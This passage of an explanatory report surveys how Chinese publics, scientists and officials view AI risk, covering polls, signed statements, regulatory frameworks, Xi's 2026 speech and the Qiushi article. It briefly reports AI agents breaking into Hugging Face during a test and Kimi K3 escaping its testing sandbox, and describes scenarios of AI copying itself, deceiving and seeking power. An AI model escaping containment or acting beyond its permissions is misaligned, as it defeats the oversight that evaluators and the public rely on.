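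The 67% was the lowest share of all 47 countries, but the highest, in Greece, was only 87%. The share who said the benefits outweigh the risks varied much more, from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria. Chinese respondents therefore differ from others more in how much good they expect from AI than in how much harm they fear.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey with similar results, in which 60 people in China and 52 in Germany assessed short descriptions of what AI might do in the next ten years. The Chinese respondents were more optimistic about what AI would do for society, and the Germans were more cautious. Yet the Chinese respondents gave risk more weight in their overall verdicts. Their views of risk and benefit predicted those verdicts about equally, with coefficients of −0.46 and 0.48, while for the Germans benefit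 (0.72) counted about twice as much as risk (−0.34).

This is weak evidence on its own. The researchers recruited whoever they could easily reach, and each participant saw only 15 of the 71 descriptions, so on average about 13 Chinese people rated each one. But Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of the two countries, which found more acceptance of AI in China but no difference in fear, and a Chinese survey in which media use was associated with how much benefit people saw in AI but not with how much risk. If the media caused this, years of good news made people more hopeful about AI but no less afraid of it.

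### The AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted by the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2025. The share of Chinese respondents who said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 78% in 2022 to about 87% in 2025. In the United States, it rose from 35% to a little under 45%. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in each country said that it made them nervous.

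Chinese respondents were also more likely to think AI would help them get things done in less time (78%, compared with 56% worldwide). They were more hopeful than most about their own jobs and the job market. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, however, Chinese respondents worried most about job loss, while people in nearly all other countries worried most about cyberattacks or the loss of human contact.

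Outsiders cannot easily check the Chinese figures. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 and may not have included them in its own published reports. It also warns that online surveys, such as the one from Melbourne, can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. These people probably use AI more and may like it better. The surveys include few retired industrial workers or farmers without smartphones.

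Neither survey included a question about extinction or loss of control, which is the bigger limitation here. The University of Melbourne and KPMG listed 13 possible negative outcomes, from job loss to environmental damage. The closest to Hawking's fear were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", and neither describes a machine that people cannot stop. The questions in the AI Index are about products and services, so a person who likes a translation app but expects superintelligence to cause human extinction could truthfully say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks.

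A November 2025 poll for the Munich Security Conference and Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) came somewhat closer. Pollsters asked about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including China and the United States, to judge 32 risks to their country, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". People said how great each risk was, how soon it might come, how bad the damage would be, whether it was growing and how well prepared their country was.

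Since 2021, AI has risen 12 places in the combined ranking of the G7, a group of rich democracies. It has risen five in the combined ranking of Brazil, China, India and South Africa, but that is weak evidence about China alone. The question doesn't define the danger, so one person may have thought of a killer drone and another of an unmanned factory. The organisers advise caution with the Chinese results because people in autocracies may not feel free to say what they think.

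### What the layoffs taught

In the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian accepts the survey results but doubts that they measure enthusiasm. Qian's explanation begins in the 1990s, when the government exposed state-owned companies to competition and then let many shrink or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. They lost more than their wages, because the work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided their homes, doctors, schools and pensions.

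The government set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers and introduced a minimum income, but the money was often too little or did not arrive. In one city, a former official embezzled the subsidies of 556 people.

Meanwhile, in the south, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Some people got rich while others lost everything, and many concluded that those who had failed were lazy or unskilled. Officials described the changes as inevitable and told people to seize new opportunities. As a state newspaper put it in 2019, "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye."

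According to Qian, people learned from this that nobody can stop a great change and that the only protection is to join it early. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, in which every new trend looks like the last chance to get on. English was seen this way around 2000, and programming in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones, although the government had repeatedly warned about its security.

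A person with this history who fears AI will use it as much as possible and tell a pollster that it is beneficial, just as someone might call learning English beneficial without enjoying it or ever needing it. Someone who simply likes AI will give the same answers. Qian therefore argues that pollsters cannot tell the two apart by asking about trust, acceptance or benefits.

Some of the other evidence supports this. Job loss is a leading worry in China, where 92% accept the use of AI, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG. On Zhihu, the most common proposal for dealing with AI's dangers was that people improve themselves and adapt. One user advised readers to learn some programming and quoted Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* on knowing yourself and your enemy. But only about 53 of the Zhihu posts in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample proposed any remedy, and about 15 of those proposed this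 one. On WeChat, where experts did most of the writing, self-improvement was the least popular remedy and laws were the most popular.

Qian's criticism is fair for questions about benefits and trust, though weaker for questions about feelings. If fear were driving the answers, more people should have said they felt worried or nervous when asked directly, but fewer than half did in each international survey. Respondents may hide their fear, or may not think of the pressure to keep up as worry. Qian also thinks that many people who did well in the 1990s really are hopeful.

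Nigerian respondents were even more optimistic about AI than Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey, and Indonesians were as excited as the Chinese in the Ipsos survey, yet neither country went through China's layoffs of state workers. The layoffs may explain something about how Chinese people talk about AI, but this kind of optimism evidently does not require them.

Pollsters could test Qian's argument. If it is right, people whose parents lost state jobs should use AI at least as much as others but fear it more, and the difference should be greatest in the north-east. Pollsters could also ask everyone whether they worry about being left behind if they do not use AI, a question the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked employees.

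Even if such a test confirmed the argument, it would show only that the surveys miss a fear of unemployment and failure. People who feared that AI would escape human control would have little reason to rush to use it, because knowing how to use it would not protect them.

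## When did Chinese scientists and officials begin to treat loss of control as a real risk?

Pollsters rarely asked Chinese people about losing control of AI, but some of the country's scientists and officials were already writing about it. A few senior computer scientists began to describe the risk in public around 2020. China's internet regulator set out a detailed scenario in September 2024, and Xi Jinping raised the danger in a public speech in July 2026. Two months later, Beijing rejected an American appeal, supported by Musk, to slow down the most advanced research.

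### Before ChatGPT

Chinese discussion of extreme risks grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the main ideas were already in print. In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight against humans and bring disaster if they did not hesitate to harm people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates this passage and others by Chinese scientists and officials.

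In the 2021 paper on human-level AI, Huang Tiejun and his co-authors warned that if the runaway self-improvement that Good called an "intelligence explosion" takes place without countermeasures, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In his 2024 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Sheehan considers the paper important because Gao Wen co-wrote it. Gao sits on several of the government's science advisory bodies and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

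In September 2021, a committee of experts advising the science ministry published six ethical norms for AI, one of which was to keep AI always under human control. The norms were not legally binding and came from a single ministry, but Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. That same month, the committee's chair, the technology policy scholar Xue Lan, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked progress in AI. The official phrase about human control therefore dates back to at least 2021, though the similar wording doesn't prove that Xi shared Xue's concern about extinction.

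The release of ChatGPT led Chinese scientists to speak more about loss of control. Andrew Yao, probably the most respected computer scientist in China, had mentioned the subject in talks since about 2020, and in 2023 he did so more often and more urgently. In June that year, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on the safety of the most advanced models, with speakers from China and the West.

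### Who signed the warnings

Chinese scientists also put their names to international statements, which differ a great deal in what they demand:

| Date | Statement | Demand | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, which Musk also signed | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi |
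| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety | Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Andrew Yao and three other computer scientists |
| March 2024 | Beijing meeting of the same dialogue | Agree on red lines that AI development must not cross | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Hongjiang Zhang |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

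In 2017, when Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu, he had the chance to ask Hawking about the risks of AI but asked about the physics of the universe instead. By 2023 he ran an AI institute at Tsinghua University and was comparing AI to nuclear technology. He said that if humankind had a choice, perhaps it would be best not to discover materials like uranium and radium. In 2024 he and Yao were senior advisers to an international report on AI safety commissioned by the British government and led by Bengio.

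Zhang's demands also grew. The statement he signed in May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction a priority but did not ask companies to stop anything, while the one he signed in October 2025 called for a ban. Hongjiang Zhang, who had sat beside him on a panel after Hawking's speech, was chairman of BAAI by 2024. Two of the three businessmen on that panel later signed a text that refers to "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

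Both men had changed jobs in the meantime, which may partly explain the shift. Sheehan points out that Chinese business leaders are less inclined and less able than American ones to shape public debates, while professors sit on the government's advisory bodies. Warning about AI is also close to a professor's job, whereas the head of a search company would have been warning about his own products.

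It is harder to tell how many Chinese scientists agree with the signatories. The same few names recur across the statements. Wasil and Durgin looked for public statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they did not cover the debate over whether such risks are likely, so their collection could not have shown that most experts were unconcerned. They call the scholars who worry about existential risk an influential minority. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, but Gao Wen, despite the 2021 paper, described general AI as a distant possibility.

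The collection is better evidence that Chinese and American experts had the same dangers in mind. Scientists and officials in both countries wrote about systems that escape human control, and the Chinese passages mention intelligence explosions, self-replication and deception. The one clear difference Wasil and Durgin found is that the Chinese material also deals with what AI might say about the Party.

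### How the danger entered official texts

In a 2024 standard for generative AI, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The standard also listed the kinds of content that a model must not produce, beginning with calls to subvert state power. Companies had to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

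The committee wrote a precise rule about users' speech, which an engineer could program quickly. It told companies only to be careful about deception, without giving a test for whether a model can deceive or a step to take if it can. But counting forbidden inputs is much easier than measuring deception, and no country could reliably test for it in 2024.

In July 2024 the Party's leaders approved a plan for economic and social reform, as they do about every five years. In one clause they called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for "safety" is again *anquan*, which is too broad to show which risks they meant, so Sheehan interpreted the clause by its place in the plan. It appears in a part on public security and emergencies, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, and directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity.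 The leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere in the plan. Sheehan therefore concludes that they were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, similar to an epidemic or an industrial disaster.

That argument is partly convincing, but an industrial disaster is different from a machine that resists its operators. The Party's own commentaries did not settle the matter. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a People's Daily article called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large models controllable.

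The internet regulator was much more explicit that September. Under its guidance, a committee published a safety framework, described in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The framework said that nobody could rule out the following course of events:

1. A future AI obtains outside resources on its own.
2. It copies itself.
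3. It becomes self-aware.
4. It seeks power and competes with humans for control.

This risk is clearly separate from the posting of forbidden content, and it is close to what Hawking described in Beijing. The mention of self-awareness also recalls Zhao Tingyang's account of the danger. An expanded edition of the framework from September 2025 added to the scenario a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before the AI acquires resources. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. In a commentary on the regulator's website, an expert explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

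In May 2026 the regulator and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to notice, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. In this more practical document, the meaning of loss of control has narrowed from a contest with humanity to an agent misbehaving at work. The narrower meaning may still be useful, because the two can start in the same way. Two months later, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

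### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. Much of his speech was about growth and diplomacy. He praised open-source AI, celebrated a new international organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) also repeated that AI must always be under human control, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

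In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin explained why those last words matter. Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is narrower, and she takes it to mean AI systems that go wrong. Xi had used the phrase in January, at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general, but this was the first time he was known to have used it specifically about AI.

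Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders share the worry about machines with the wrong goals. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he sees flaws in the models themselves as well as in their use. But she thought an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power as AI spreads. Someone who lets a chatbot make all their decisions has lost control in this sense, even if the chatbot obeys every instruction.

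Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. She connects this change with the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials thought it enough to regulate applications, and did not consider extinction as near or as serious as some Western researchers did. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it understands their concerns.

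If Lu is right, the change could also be reversed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that depends on how strong the leaders think China's technology and economy are. The leaders were confident enough to talk about safety in the summer of 2026, but they might again treat it as optional if they felt China was falling behind.

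Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's words to lead soon to more tests before companies release a model and stricter rules on what they may release. She also took the speech to mean that China would not give up open-source models yet. The combination is awkward for anyone worried about control, because a company cannot recall a model that people all over the world have downloaded.

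### Fudan's contract with superintelligence

At a forum of the same conference, a group from Fudan University presented a report on the ethics of superintelligence. Yang, Chen and colleagues write in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026) that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is turning from something people imagine into a real problem. Their expert advisers include a member of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so the subject had reached people who help write technical standards.

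Yang and colleagues at Fudan reject three common assumptions about AI: that it will develop smoothly from today's systems to superintelligence, that its abilities can be sorted into levels, and that it is a tool. They consider the tool view short-sighted because it hides what makes advanced AI different. Zhou Zhihua and Yuan Wei had relied on that view to argue that AI was not dangerous, and Xi called AI a "trusted tool" a few weeks after the date on the report.

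The group's own theory is less clear. The group calls the danger "spherical", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, and "existential". It uses "existential" less for extinction than for changes in how people exist, as they come to live inside intelligent systems and depend on them. Those changes could happen without anyone dying, so not every Chinese use of "existential risk" expresses agreement with Hawking.

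Yang and colleagues propose an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Software would watch for ethical friction and suspend any conflict it could not settle. People would then discuss the case and make the final decision. The group contrasts this with a contract that states accept only out of necessity and that any of them may leave once it is strong enough. But a superintelligence would be much stronger than the people in the contract, and the report's introduction does not explain what would make it keep the agreement. Suspending a conflict also raises the problem of control again, because the machine would have to allow itself to be suspended.

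### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk made similar appeals the same weekend. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied the following Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

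Amodei had given Beijing an easy reason to refuse the slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. Even a government that greatly feared losing control of AI might reject a slowdown designed to keep it in second place, so we can't infer much from the refusal about how seriously Beijing takes the danger.

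The Chinese regulator published a third edition of its safety framework in the same week. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that this edition covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using the most advanced models, and AI that improves itself. Self-improvement had been a step in Hawking's argument nine years earlier. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

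The Ministry of State Security had other priorities. In an essay published on 13 September, its minister, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). He also warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"; Puel, 2026) likewise links China's AI drive to the need to preserve the Party's control. Both descriptions fit Chen's essay better than they fit the internet regulator's framework, which describes AI itself seeking power.

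The strongest official warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to the article, signed Qing Yuan, the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. The article also warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. This is Bostrom's version of the argument, which concerns AI's goals rather than consciousness. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

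A Communist Party theory journal published an article telling readers that AI could end the human race. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Even so, it differs from coverage in 2017, when Xinhua attributed the claim to foreign businessmen and a physicist.

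The remedies in *Qiushi* are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants red lines, better monitoring and AI that stays under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Because countries distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends that they first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. This is sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the threat to human survival until last, even though Qing Yuan also complains that governance is too slow for the technology.

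Three days later Xi met President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The short Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, after more calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relays these remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. In 2021 he had put his name to the paper containing the sentence about an inevitable catastrophe. These views are consistent if he thinks that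 countermeasures will be ready in time, and the paper did propose some.

### Rules and money

Few of these texts require much action on loss of control. The safety frameworks describe risks and principles, while the guidelines on agents go further by specifying what developers must be able to do. But Chinese standards allow companies to commission an outside safety assessment without requiring it, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was still speeding up its research into a broader AI law. Lu describes the requirements on the underlying models as modest.

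China usually regulates AI in small steps, which can add up. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The News International that the state has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, and that in 2026 it moved from regulating the content AI produces to regulating the actions it takes. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks Beijing's central authority over infrastructure and business might help it respond to a disaster faster than Washington could. Wang cautioned that neither government seems ready for a loss of control.

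American models are no longer the only ones that need such rules. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Moonshot had announced the model at the time of the Shanghai conference where Xi called for measures against loss of control.

The government has mainly funded the spread of AI. The latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and lower rents. Yao and his fellow signatories had asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. By 2024, university groups and the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory were publishing a growing amount of safety research, but the leading Chinese companies published relatively little.

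Zhipu, one of those companies, shows how little a signed commitment can constrain a developer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it became the first Chinese firm to sign an international set of safety commitments, and its chief executive had already signed the Beijing statement on red lines. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A model that trains itself would not necessarily escape control, but it is a step towards the process that the Party's theory journal had just described as a possible threat to human survival.

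Sheehan quotes an old Party saying that advisers often bring up when they discuss AI: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The word translated as "security" is presumably *anquan* again. An official who believes the saying can take warnings about runaway machines seriously and still conclude that slowing down is the unsafe choice.

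## How do Chinese and Western accounts of the danger differ, and why?

In March 2026, eight months before *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival, The New York Times' Beijing correspondent Vivian Wang asked why so few people in China seemed to expect AI to end in catastrophe. Her article, *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, began with Seedance 2.0, a Chinese program that generates realistic video. When it came out, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs would soon be obsolete. The Chinese director Jia Zhangke made a short film with it and wrote that he wasn't worried, because movies had always coexisted with new technology.

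Neither reaction was about human extinction, and neither were the Melbourne and KPMG survey figures on AI's benefits and risks that Wang uses as evidence. Why Chinese people like AI more is a separate question from why fewer of them talk about extinction, and an explanation for one may not explain the other.

### Four points of difference

Western warnings are mostly about the survival of the human species. In September 2026, a former Anthropic employee said the people building AI believed it could "kill us all". China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI the same month that did not mention extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in her Bloomberg column. He put deepfakes and influence campaigns first and the theft of sensitive data second. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his fear that hostile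 use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises one of the ministry's examples, networks of programs that produce convincing, human-sounding talk so cheaply that they could threaten the Party's leadership.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing a security minister with software engineers. Chen's job is to protect the Party from subversion, and an American counterpart would probably also dwell on foreign influence. Two years earlier, China's internet regulator, which has a different job, had described AI competing with humans for control.

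The accounts also differ on who does the harm. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Chen mostly described people using AI as a weapon. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. These measures could work on a system in a Chinese data centre, but would work less well if it had copied itself to servers abroad. The regulator's own scenario includes an AI copying itself.

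Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School links this confidence to the political system. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that people hold the Party responsible for what AI does to society because it claims to lead everything. He thinks talk of inevitability and technical complexity lets everyone in the West avoid that responsibility.

So in the Chinese account, the government should act. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's demand for a comprehensive system to prevent and control the risks. In the United States, more than a thousand people, from nearly all of the leading AI companies, signed a statement supporting Amodei's idea of pacing development. But the difference is smaller than this suggests, because Musk asked American governors for regulation in 2017, and Amodei wanted the government to clear away legal obstacles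 so that companies could coordinate. Although the public has no more say in Beijing than in the United States, Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, objects that under Amodei's plan the companies would help design the system meant to restrain them, while the public could only trust them, whether they sped up or slowed down.

China firmly refused to slow AI development. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability". *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic") (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese developers who dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy.

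The American president, Donald Trump, reacted in much the same way. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and said that the talk of runaway AI was a hoax and that slowing down would only benefit China. The heads of a few American laboratories therefore disagreed with both governments about slowing down more than the two countries disagreed with each other.

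### Robot taxis and deleted posts

Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (September 2026) suggests that the optimism comes from practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society accustomed to rapid change. Wang's article includes versions of all three reasons, as well as two that Xinhua leaves out, censorship and the ban on independent trade unions.

The practical benefits of AI are easy to see in China. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots save people from queuing at the hospital, and most of the leading models are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told Wang that dangers such as unemployment still felt remote.

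This is a good explanation of why people like AI products but a poor one of why few people fear extinction. In 2015 William Wang dismissed the danger because AI was still bad at so many things, and some of those who now fear the worst work at Anthropic, with some of the most useful AI in the world. Use alone doesn't make people hopeful either. Young Americans use AI frequently, yet only 18% feel hopeful about it, according to a Gallup poll cited in openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*.

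The government has also promoted AI heavily. An August 2025 plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But promotion does not always work. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a cheerful 1999 pop song about Windows 98, as "New Bot", with a video about robots. Asterisk reports that the remake was not a hit, and that people kept listening to the original and lamenting that such an optimistic time would never return.

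Censorship is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Censors have deleted posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. Wang writes only that officials "may" be silencing pessimists.

The state-run Global Times has treated American warnings of human extinction more gently than an American plan for dealing with the danger. On 10 September 2026 it reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The website Guangming Online carried the report under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning", which Cowhig (2026) translates in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Three days after its report, the Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay and the plan in it in an editorial.

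Censorship therefore explains the shortage of complaints about Chinese products much better than it explains the shortage of doomers. It may still make doomers rarer indirectly, because people who never hear about crashes have less reason to doubt that engineers can control their machines.

Trust in regulation may do more to keep people calm than the deletion of posts. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones. If such trust keeps people calm, they should become more worried when the authorities do. Repeating the same poll questions after the *Qiushi* article could test this.

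China's ban on independent unions explains even less of the difference over extinction. Western unions have been among the loudest critics of AI, but unions mainly defend jobs, and the people who warned of extinction were physicists, businesspeople and researchers. Chinese workers have also protested without a union. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan wrote a letter against Baidu's robotaxis, saying that their trade was "on the brink of extinction". The letter spread across the country, but the rollout of robotaxis continued.

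A broader version of this explanation is more convincing. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letters of 2015 and 2023, and such a group needs freedom to campaign. Bequelin writes that the Chinese authorities consistently do not tolerate independent organising. There is some room, since Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, works on AI safety. But a Chinese scientist who wants to warn the public has fewer organisations to turn to and more reason to speak through a government committee.

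### Progress and the fear of falling behind

By Bequelin's figures, China's economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and output per person grew nearly fiftyfold. The country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres in 2025. The grandmother of Afra Wang, a technology writer quoted in The New York Times, once walked five hours to buy a clock so that the children would know when to leave for school, and delivery drones now fly above her apartment.

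People who have lived through China's boom have good reason to expect the next technology to help them too. But Nigerians were even more optimistic in the Melbourne survey, and they have had no comparable boom. Millions of Chinese state workers also lost their jobs in those decades. A railway has no goals of its own, so a good record with railways is weak evidence about superintelligence.

Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts with the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. Current job prospects can hardly explain why young Chinese are hopeful. Asterisk puts youth unemployment in China at close to 17%, and the writer in openDemocracy thinks the Chinese job market is doing worse overall than the American one. Expectations could still differ, since someone who grew up during a boom may see a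 bad year as temporary.

Fear of falling behind is a different kind of explanation, because it can make people adopt a technology they don't trust. Chinese pupils learn the saying "those who fall behind get beaten", which Mao adapted in 1956 from a speech by Stalin. It refers to the "Century of Humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars, when industrial powers defeated a China that had not industrialised. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", an unfortunate choice of words given the Opium Wars.

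The fear of losing the race explains the refusal to slow down better than the other explanations do. It fits people who accept the danger and want to go ahead anyway, as Jiang Xiaoyuan did in 2017. But Americans have the same fear, so it cannot explain why one country has more doomers than the other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI. Palantir's head said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, and Scale AI's head told a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled in three years.

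### Is it philosophy?

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent who writes about Eastern and Western thought, argues in Asia Times that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers have long regarded intelligence as continuous with nature, so an intelligent machine extends human order rather than competing with it. Western thinkers treated knowledge as liberation but also feared being punished for it, from *Frankenstein* to the atomic bomb. Krikke quotes the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming, who calls humanity the "self-conscious agent" of the creative transformation of Heaven and Earth. That role gives people a duty to use their powers responsibly, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will cooperate with them.

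Bequelin explains the difference through history and institutions instead. He cites the late Qing reformer Kang Youwei, whose contemporaries blamed Chinese culture for the country's decline. Kang replied that Europe's strength and China's weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy" and came from material power. Kang was writing about the strength of nations, so the quotation doesn't refute Krikke, whom Bequelin does not mention. Bequelin also thinks language has some influence. The Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", which makes AI sound like one more product of human labour.

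The Chinese debate gives stronger grounds for doubting Krikke. Zhao Tingyang drew on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia* and still considered superintelligence a threat to humanity's existence, while Song-Chun Zhu found a solution to the problem in an ancient character, so the same tradition evidently supports both alarm and calm. That tradition also cannot have changed much between 2017 and 2026, yet over that period Chinese scientists and officials began to speak very differently about loss of control.

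Science fiction is no more reliable as an explanation. The writer in openDemocracy contrasts *The Terminator* with an unfinished Chinese novel of 1902, in which foreign leaders come to Nanjing in 2062 to celebrate China as a superpower. But Chinese internet users who feared an AI takeover had also seen *The Matrix*, and in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider says that the people building AI in the West grew up on stories about utopias. Fiction could explain almost anything Americans do if dystopias account for their fear and utopias for their ambition.

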